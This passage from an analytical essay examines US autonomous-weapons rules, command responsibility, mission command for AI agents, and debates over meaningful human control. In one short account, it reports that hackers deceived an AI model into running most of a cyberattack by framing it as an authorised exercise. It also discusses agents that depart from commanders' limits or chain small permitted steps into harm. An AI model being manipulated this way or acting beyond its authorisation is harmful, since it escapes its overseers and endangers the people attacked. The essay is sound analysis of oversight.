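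Senior people often describe the rule as stricter than it is. The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text does not require this. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar mistake in 2021. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him, noting that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS was writing about the 2012 version, but the 2023 version is the same on both points.

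President Trump has gone further than either of them. According to Good Morning America (2026), he told *Time* in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions and said, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it." Memorandum 11, which he signed two months later, contains no such rule.

Before a weapon reaches the field, its developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. They must show that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, the weapon must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to a duty of obedience, and it covers the time and place of an attack much better than the attack's purpose.

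Many autonomous weapons then need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By then the developers must have demonstrated that operators can understand and deactivate the system, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon goes through the process again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

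The exemptions are wide:

| Type of weapon | Who or what selects the target | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended for autonomous use | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack by striking objects, not people | The weapon, while an operator can intervene | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels by striking objects, not people | The weapon, while an operator can intervene | Not required |
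| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | The weapon | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Required before development and again before fielding |

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The general duties to test the weapon and check its legality would remain. The 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

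The four officials approve weapons from outside the operational chain of command. The combatant commander may then use a weapon only in keeping with its testing and approval, and using it in a new way or changing how it works can require the officials to approve it again. This limit on the commander supports the view that existing structures can accommodate AI. But the commander who answers for a strike depends on other people's judgement of the weapon, as under the proposed robotics command.

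### Weapons and software at the edges

A weapon's category under the directive depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate with one another autonomously, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Used this way, the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon. If a unit stopped requiring the operator's decision, it might have an autonomous weapon without changing any hardware. A commander who did this without the necessary approval would breach the directive.

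Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator selected a formation, which counts as a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt its tanks one by one. If they did so unlawfully, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible. The directive settles part of this. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, so the swarm may not attack every tank of the right type. But a drone may have no reliable way to tell which tanks belonged to the formation.

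AI agents fit the categories even less well. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall. The glossary partly resolves this by defining an operator as a person, so an agent cannot be one. If an agent picks a target and passes it to a drone, and no person selects that target, no operator has selected it. The agent and the drone together should therefore count as an autonomous weapon and require the senior officials' approval, unless an exemption applies.

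However, the directive applies only to weapons. A developer could present the agent as planning software and the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, and neither would need senior approval on its own. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". The directive also excludes cyber weapons, however autonomous they are.

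### The revision that was due in September

Memorandum 11 gave the Secretary 90 days to issue the update, which made it due on 3 September 2026. By early December there appeared to be no public report of its release and no new text to compare with the 2023 version. The department may be late, or it may have finished a revision without publicising it. The memorandum separately called for a classified annex.

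Senator Ruben Gallego had warned against haste in a letter to Hegseth, asking what would protect service members, allies and partners if a revision compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the executive branch can waive, reinterpret or "quietly" revise such directives without congressional approval. The Secretary has no duty to tell the public about a change, but must tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain it, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

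Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The Pentagon already had to review its directives every ten years, according to an insider's account in War on the Rocks. Annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but the standard a commander must meet could change several times in the life of one weapon.

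### Command responsibility as a test of control

The promise that someone in the chain will always answer for AI partly concerns criminal law. The relevant doctrine is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that the commanders should have prevented or punished. An American military commission applied a severe form of it in Manila in 1945. It convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control Japanese troops who had murdered civilians across the Philippines, although American attacks had badly disrupted his communications. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and the Army hanged him.

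International tribunals later settled on three elements, which prosecutors must prove in addition to the crime itself:

- The accused was the superior of those who committed the crime and had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did.
- The accused knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crime or had already done so.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those responsible.

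The command relationship can pass through several layers, so a general may be liable for what a private did. A commander's distance from the troops can still help the defence. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating and disciplining troops in another country.

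Congress has written command responsibility into the rules for trying enemy prisoners before military commissions. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American troops, has no equivalent offence, so prosecutors usually have to charge a commander with dereliction of duty or with taking part in a subordinate's crime.

Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility: A Model for Defining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), proposed using the doctrine of command responsibility to test human control over autonomous weapons. This would replace the vague phrase "meaningful human control" with questions that courts have practice in answering. A court might ask whether the brigade commander could have recalled the drone swarm after launch, whether test reports gave the commander reason to know that the drones would keep searching for targets after the tanks scattered, and whether the commander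 had set a time limit or a boundary. A weapon can fail this test even if every officer above it signed the order, so the test is more demanding than Memorandum 11's definition, under which the chain stays unbroken whatever the software does.

A serious objection to applying the doctrine to machines is that command responsibility depends on a crime committed by someone else. A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, and courts do not attribute one to software. If a drone kills a family because it misread an image, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented and no offender to punish. Miller's proposal partly survives this objection because the elements can still describe good control, although they would not be enough to convict anyone.

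Filler (2026) answers the objection by making the commander directly liable for recklessly deploying a system, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The offence would be the commander's own, so prosecutors would not need to show that the machine was guilty of a crime. Whether they could bring the charge depends on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, whereas the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. American military law treats a killing through culpable negligence as involuntary manslaughter, but prosecutors seldom bring that charge for mistakes in combat.

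The US military's response to a 2015 strike in Afghanistan shows how cautious it is about bringing criminal charges. In October of that year, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew had the right coordinates for the intended target, a different building, but the aircraft's sensors pointed them to an empty field. They chose the hospital because it roughly matched a description of the target. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them, after its investigators concluded that nobody meant to hit a hospital.

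Filler's answer works best when a commander ignores a known limit, for example by sending a swarm that developers had tested only over open desert into a crowded town. The directive would help the prosecution because it requires combatant commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. If the same swarm went wrong over the desert, the directive would help the defence, since a commander who had followed the approved procedure could hardly be called reckless. The officials who approved the weapon would not have deployed it. Some writers call such a case a responsibility gap. The Navy could still remove the commander for loss of confidence, as it did after the *McCain* collision, without proving a crime.

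## The view that a machine can hold bounded authority under mission command

Some military researchers argue that commanders should treat an AI agent that plans its own steps as a subordinate with limited authority. Treating software as equipment works well for a torpedo but is less convincing for such an agent. The researchers point out that commanders have never been able to watch everyone they command. A captain who sends a platoon over a ridge loses sight of it and may lose radio contact too. Armies have long experience of keeping that platoon working towards the captain's purpose, and on this view much of that experience applies to machines.

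Some evidence suggests that close supervision limits what machines can do. In experiments by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soldiers' attempts to micromanage their drones and ground robots slowed reactions and restricted tactics, according to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*. An enemy can also jam the radio link that constant supervision needs.

### How mission command works

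In mission command, the superior states the intent and limits, and the subordinate chooses the means. The approach grew out of Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, when officers realised that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought the benefit of a superior's constant intervention was "largely illusory", because the superior takes over other people's work and then has too much to do.

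The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. In mission orders, commanders tell subordinates what to do and why, but leave the method open. In April 1864, for example, General Grant told General Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources, and asked only to see Sherman's plan. In reply, Sherman showed that he understood the wider purpose by promising to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies.

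Disciplined initiative is a duty as well as a freedom. Subordinates follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, then do what will achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. If they can't reach the commander, they must depart from orders that no longer fit. In the 1943 invasion of Sicily, winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, which helped to protect the beach landings.

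Mission command requires trust, which the manual traces to shared experience, common education and a common professional language. Commanders control less trusted units more tightly. Practice has often fallen short. Before the manual appeared, General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported. Those who defend giving a machine bounded authority can therefore fairly ask critics to compare it with real officers rather than ideal ones.

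### Which principles carry over to software

In 2020 the Association of the United States Army published a sceptical assessment by the security scholar Robert Bunker, who pointed out that machines have no morals or emotions and that mission command was written only with people in mind. Bunker thought machines could meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust, and gave a mixed verdict on the other four. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) changed all four mixed verdicts to yes and left out competence.

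| Principle | What it rests on between people | 2020 verdict | 2026 verdict | Substitute in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Shared experience and confidence in each other | No | No | The commander's one-way confidence in a tested system |
| Shared understanding | Common training, doctrine and language | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | A working model of the mission and its constraints |
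| Commander's intent | A grasp of the purpose behind the order | Yes and no | Yes | Goals and constraints in a form software can use |
| Mission orders | Freedom to choose the method | Yes and no | Yes | Software that plans its own way to a stated result |
| Disciplined initiative | Judgement about when the plan no longer fits | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | Risk thresholds, reporting triggers and fallback procedures |
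| Risk acceptance | Willingness to act under uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Calculated probabilities and limits |

The newer conclusions are based on a literature review, recent advances in AI and a fictional mission that Hepworth and colleagues wrote. The fictional mission, in which the machine works, can illustrate what the idea would involve, but it is not evidence that a real machine could do it.

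### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control, which they understand as one person supervising a system closely enough to intervene, with meaningful human command. The commander would set the purpose and limits, and the machine would act on its own within them. Control would then come from a whole team and its procedures, including the designers who build in constraints, the testers who certify the machine and the troops who train with it. Robots would have the equivalent of a rank to indicate which missions they suit. A machine could also divide its mission into parts and subdelegate them to other machines, with no person at the next level.

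In their story, a commander under fire must evacuate an unconscious soldier, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky. The commander gives a spoken order to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, putting concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

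Under the Army's manual, a human driver would have been right to do the same. But the story also shows a conflict between bounded authority and disciplined initiative. Disciplined initiative lets a subordinate set aside an instruction that no longer serves the purpose, but a commander sets a limit partly so that it will hold when nobody can intervene. In the story, the 5% limit failed just when the commander lost contact.

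Defenders could reply that the 5% figure was only a trigger for consultation, and that a sensible order would also set firmer limits, such as a ban on entering a minefield. Human orders work this way too, since a lieutenant who abandons the plan must still obey the rules of engagement. This is a good reply, but it means somebody must mark each limit as firm or flexible for the machine beforehand, while officers usually know the difference from their training.

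Losing contact also leaves a commander with the authority to stop a machine but not the power to do so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts an agent as delegated rather than autonomous as long as someone retains authority to revoke or override its goals. The evacuation vehicle would still count as delegated in the radio dead zone, even though the commander could not have recalled it. A court applying command responsibility, however, would ask whether the commander could actually have prevented the harm.

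Hepworth and colleagues think the accountability gap is only apparent, because human decisions always lead up to a machine's deployment. They argue that controls held by a team would make the military unit as a whole accountable. This gives investigators a list of people to question, but criminal courts try individuals. If the designer, the tester and the commander each did their own job properly, no individual may be accountable.

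### Signing for a machine's actions in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, an earlier work with the same main title, Devitt (2023) also considers collective responsibility but concludes that actions in war must be tied to specific people. Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a document that a commander signs before a mission to authorise what a machine may do while no human can intervene. It is meant for operations too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defence, and for those too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as a long undersea patrol.

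The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a cyber attack or speeding up a patrol until people could judge each decision. The signing commander would need to know the machine intimately, while more senior leaders could rely on a summary of its main decision points and limits. Devitt leaves the exact contents to each country but suggests that a directive should state:

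- what the machine can do, where it is vulnerable, and the terrain, weather and team it needs;
- which types of mission the commander authorises, and within what limits;
- the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for functions the manufacturer designed and for behaviour the commander authorised;
- safety procedures, and plans for recovering a damaged machine;
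- what records the machine must keep for later review.

The document an officer signs is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. Both documents direct what others do later, when lives may be at stake, and both depend on the signer being well informed. Devitt argues that a commander who received only selected facts cannot be morally responsible for the result. An officer who signed without seeing a machine's failed tests would be much like a misled patient.

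Devitt acknowledges that care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. Patients have used them since the 1970s, yet there is plenty of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from it. Experiments are needed to establish whether AI systems do stay within their limits. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, want a machine that will deviate when the mission requires it.

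Another weakness of the comparison with a care directive is that a machine must apply its directive by itself, whereas a doctor or relative reads the patient's directive at the bedside and may notice that the patient never had this situation in mind. Even under Eisenhower's advance nuclear instructions, an officer still had to judge whether the conditions had been met.

An advance control directive is also an unusual kind of mission order. Devitt expects it to set out far more options and decision paths than an order to a person would. John Boyd, an American air force strategist, thought the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated", according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. Officers can leave things unstated because they share a background. A directive for a machine has to state them, which makes it more like the detailed orders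 that mission command was supposed to replace. That may be the safer way to instruct a machine, but it weakens the claim that armies already know how to do so.

### Building intent into the software

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, propose putting the commander's preferences into the program itself. Their *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) had still required immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets, partly because AI could not yet interpret intent accurately. By May 2026, they were arguing in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of a strike comes too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little real choice. Asking permission at every earlier step, they argued, would lose the advantage of speed.

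The proposed alternative, Synthesized Command and Control, translates intent into constraints and weightings before the operation. It represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which the frequency f reflects how quickly and often something changes. Lasting elements such as the objective and policy limits have low frequencies, and rapid reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. Near a town, for example, a commander might reduce the weight on rapid switching between targets and keep full weight on the assigned objective.

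It is hard to see how an army would use this, because Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or how to turn an order into W(f), and they report no trial. S(f) means the system's behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in the caption to their diagram. Speed is also a poor guide to what a commander wants, since breaking off an attack when a child runs into the road is a very fast reaction that a commander would want. The weighting is supposed to vary with context, so it could make an exception for the child, but only if the software identified the situation correctly.

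They could answer the doubt they raised in 2025 by saying that the software no longer has to interpret intent, because people interpret it when they choose the weights. But those people may be a contractor's engineers. The commander would then be responsible for an interpretation that someone outside the chain of command made months earlier.

### Whether testing can replace trust

In all these proposals, testing replaces much of the trust that officers place in one another. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether it can. They collected 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for instance, that repeated trials sample a stable process and that results stay valid until somebody changes the system. AI agents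 weaken all eight assumptions. An agent with a memory can behave differently after a month at sea even though its certified software hasn't changed. Officers change too, but their superiors keep working with them and notice the changes.

One of their examples concerns disciplined initiative. A system reorders priorities across several levels of command, either because new intelligence justifies the change or because the system has misread the commander's intent. The new priorities are the same in both cases, so a tester who sees only them can't tell good initiative from disobedience. A commander with the same doubt about a colonel can ask for the colonel's reasons and weigh them against what the commander knows of the colonel from long acquaintance.

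Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from published methods rather than from trials of agents, and classified testing may be better. They also think that, as methods mature, testers could support narrower claims: that a system behaves acceptably within a defined mission, that software enforces particular limits while it runs, and that its behaviour varies by a known amount. Such evidence would need an expiry condition, and someone would have to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. That could be enough to certify an evacuation vehicle for a certain kind of terrain. It would be much harder to certify something like Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 and whose agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

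Testing cannot replace liability. As *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out, a court can punish a commander but not a robot. The victims of a wrongful strike want somebody to answer for it, even if a reliable machine needs no deterrent. Under Devitt's scheme, the commander who signed would have to answer, which gives the commander a good reason to authorise as little as possible.

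### Intent and the unforeseen case

Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it finds a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens and helping would reveal its position. The example shows that a directive must cover failures to act as well as actions. But planners can write a rule for this case only because Devitt thought of it, and the vessel will also face cases that nobody anticipated.

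People also handle such cases badly, as the gunship crew at Kunduz did. A machine could at least have a fixed response to anything unfamiliar, such as holding fire or returning to base. Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar of weapons that exceed their time or area limits. This is the proponents' best reply, and it works wherever doing nothing is reasonably safe, but it would not have helped the wounded soldier stuck behind the fallen tree.

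A fixed response also depends on the machine recognising that a case is unfamiliar. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs to fool it. Nothing in that reading would make the machine stop. If it then passed "enemy truck" to another machine as a task, the second would have even less chance of catching the mistake, however faithfully it followed the commander's intent.

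## The view that authorisation alone is not human control

Officers can properly authorise every step of an operation that none of them understands or could change. Senior officials approve a weapon, a brigade commander orders its use within the rules of engagement, and an operator switches it on. If the software then attacks the wrong vehicle for a reason nobody foresaw, investigators will find valid permission at every level. Critics of relying on the chain of command accept that permission matters, but argue that a system is under human control only if somebody also understands it and can affect what it does.

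### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, gives this argument its fullest form. It sets two conditions for control, called tracking and tracing, both adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. That theory explains why we excuse some people for what they do, and machines can fail in ways similar to those people. For example, a person with a severe phobia may see good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person acts on somebody else's reasons.

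Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It depends on how the system would behave if those facts were different. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if there were children at the target. The system tracks that reason only if it would detect children who were there, would not report children who weren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly. A good record doesn't establish this. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies reliably, but it had learned to look for snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. A weapon with the same kind of flaw could pass its tests, and every official who read the results could approve it.

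The relevant reasons need not be the operator's, since a self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry. They need not be good reasons either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control if the weapon does what she wants, and she is guilty because she has that control.

Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person who both understood what the system could do and recognised that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person may have acted long before the harm, as a drunk driver does when deciding to drink.

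Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing through a chain of command can fail even when no one intends misuse. Suppose a drone recognises tanks well in summer but confuses them with buses in snow. Its programmers know this, but they assume that commanders will decide when to use the drone and don't feel responsible for its use. A colonel knows that she will answer for any strike, but her brief training left her believing that an approved drone works in all weathers. In January she orders an attack, and the drone hits a bus. The colonel is responsible under the chain of command, but tracing still fails because no one both understood the drone and accepted responsibility for its use.

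The condition has a loophole, because a person can also satisfy it by being "in the position to understand" the system. A colonel who has the manual but hasn't read it arguably qualifies, in which case she was negligent. That judgement is fair only if she had the time and training to absorb the manual, and official approval of the drone doesn't show that she did.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody meets the tracing condition, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that we can justly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so its makers and operators eventually can't predict what it will do, and the usual grounds for blaming them disappear.

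Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007 by considering who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. He argued that programmers cannot fairly be held responsible for choices the machine came to make on its own, particularly if they had warned of the risk. Nor can a commander fairly be held responsible for targets the machine chose, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

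A leading reply is that good procedure can make authorisation enough for human control. According to Mark Roorda, commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons will behave as intended. A commander who uses one anywhere else has made a culpable choice, to which responsibility can be traced. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person to be present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that a commander can do everything the procedure demands. Drawing on the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to judge before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could shut it down at once.

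One of their own examples suggests a more direct answer to Matthias. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot predict the result but is still responsible for relying on the coin. In the same way, a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for the gamble, so unpredictability alone doesn't create a gap. A gap remains for people like the colonel, who did not know that they were gambling. It is narrower than the one Matthias and Sparrow described, but official approval may make it more likely, because approval persuades a commander that the weapon is safe to use.

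### DiNapoli's case against "the loop"

Officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. A human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can override it. In July, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) urged the Pentagon to stop judging AI in these terms, giving four reasons in *The End of the Loop*.

People can define the loop however they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means keeping a distance from the car ahead. The Air Force has the same difficulty with the uncrewed aircraft it is developing to fly alongside fighters. The fighter pilot would give these aircraft general instructions, and experts disagree about whether that puts the pilot in the loop, on it or outside it.

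The phrase also sets no minimum for what the person must contribute. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identified nine roles that people may have in automated decisions, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" kept in place to preserve a job. A person in any of these roles counts as a human in the loop. DiNapoli's military example is C-RAM, the Army's land-based version of the Phalanx gun, which detects incoming rockets and mortar shells and fires at them. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator said that this amounts to pressing a button with barely enough time to react.

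Third, DiNapoli complains that talk of the loop draws attention to whoever is using a machine when it fails, and away from the people who designed and tested it. Finally, he objects that the phrase puts the machine at the centre and people around it, when people should be in command. This last objection is his weakest, since a better phrase would not by itself give anyone more control.

DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with a baseline test, under which human control is generally meaningful if a person keeps "the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. How much a person must understand depends on the job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but the Army would hesitate to issue a mortar whose designers didn't know how it worked. DiNapoli applies this test to an intelligence analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst shapes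 the list by wording the request carefully, but this control is an illusion if the platform's developers don't understand how it produces its answers.

He would apply the test to target-finding software as well as weapons. At a Pentagon technology demonstration in 2020, one system combined data from many sources, another turned the data into target coordinates, and a third matched the targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 did not cover these systems because they were not weapons.

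People can exercise control at three stages, according to DiNapoli, and having less of it at one stage requires more at another.

| Stage | How people exercise control | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | They set limits in advance and test whether the system keeps to them | C-RAM in fully automatic mode | The designers may not have foreseen the situation |
| Operation | They take part in the decision, with real understanding and a real choice | An operator who does more than press a button by reflex | There may be too little time |
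| Supervision | They watch the results and correct the system as a whole | An officer who adjusts a drone swarm after some drones depart from the mission | The first mistakes come before the correction |

C-RAM therefore appears in the article both as an example of rubber-stamping and as a success. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because DiNapoli thinks control comes mainly from the engineers who decided what counts as an incoming round, and that the operator's button adds little. As with the Phalanx, this argument is convincing when an instrument can measure the features that define a target, but much less so for a drone looking for one man in a city.

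DiNapoli drops the requirement that a person be able to intervene so that good design can count as control. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares include this requirement, but he considers it too narrow because many countries already use defensive weapons that leave no time to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wrote one of the three, is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

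DiNapoli also argues that accountability follows naturally once a state has ensured control. In his example, a commander sends a drone to kill a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If there were many men in blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. If it could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, he says that "perhaps" the people who trained the operators are responsible. His hesitation is understandable, since this is very close to the colonel's case. Several people held part of the knowledge or part of the authority, and it is far from clear that anyone had both.

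Another of his examples shows that a machine can comply with the law and still fail to track a commander's reasons. An armed drone follows enemy fighters out of a crowded street and fires as soon as the likely civilian deaths are no longer excessive under the law. A human might have waited until the fighters were one block further on, where there would have been no civilians, but nothing in the drone's instructions made it wait.

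### The *McCain* collision and the moral crumple zone

DiNapoli's main evidence that people overlook designers is the 2017 collision of the *John S. McCain*. The destroyer was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* before dawn in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers when the captain ordered the crew to staff a second station, the lee helm. As the crew tried to transfer the propeller controls there, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering too, and the helmsman thought the ship had lost steering. The lee helmsman then slowed only the left propeller, which turned the ship faster to the left, into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

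The steering had worked throughout. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that pressing one emergency button on the console would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The captain had authority over everyone on the bridge, but no one there, including him, had been properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency.

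That last fact comes from the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), but the report attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It criticised the captain for ignoring advice from three of his officers to bring in a more specialised watch team in good time.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship, which led to poor training and procedures, and lists the crew's mistakes as contributing factors. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made those mistakes more likely, that the written instructions didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, and that the crew were badly short of sleep. The two investigations agree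 on much of what happened, but the Navyblamed the crew's ignorance of the console mainly on the crew, while the NTSB blamed it on the organisation that had assigned them to it.

DiNapoli connects the collision with the idea of a moral crumple zone, from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers blamed on human error. Operators there had shut off cooling pumps, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. But operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the causes, and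 the technicians had had no way to see the fault.

The *McCain* fits the idea only partly. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training on the console, but it also removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, who was far from being the nearest operator. The better evidence is that the Navy blamed officers up the chain of command but not the designers. DiNapoli cites press reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the bridge system had faced any known consequences. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reported that the Navy decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical controls, so it corrected the design without publicly holding anyone responsible for it.

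### The authority gap

On the *McCain*, people had a few minutes to understand what was happening. With faster systems, they may have no time. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes an "authority gap" between what a commander may decide and what a system does before anyone can step in. He says the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

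Oktenli identifies two problems besides speed. An AI agent may take hundreds of small steps a minute that are each permissible but together cause serious harm. An enemy may also manipulate a system into bypassing its restraints. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that state-linked hackers had deceived its model by presenting their attack as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the attack, which targeted about thirty organisations, with humans involved at only a handful of points.

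Oktenli goes too far in claiming that a system acts without authority whenever it finishes before a human can intervene. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun has authorised it to fire, even without the chance to judge each shot. Oktenli is more persuasive about accumulated steps. An officer might permit an agent to search an intelligence database, move a drone and send coordinates to an artillery unit, without considering that it could do all three in a row. In that case, it is doubtful that anyone authorised the result.

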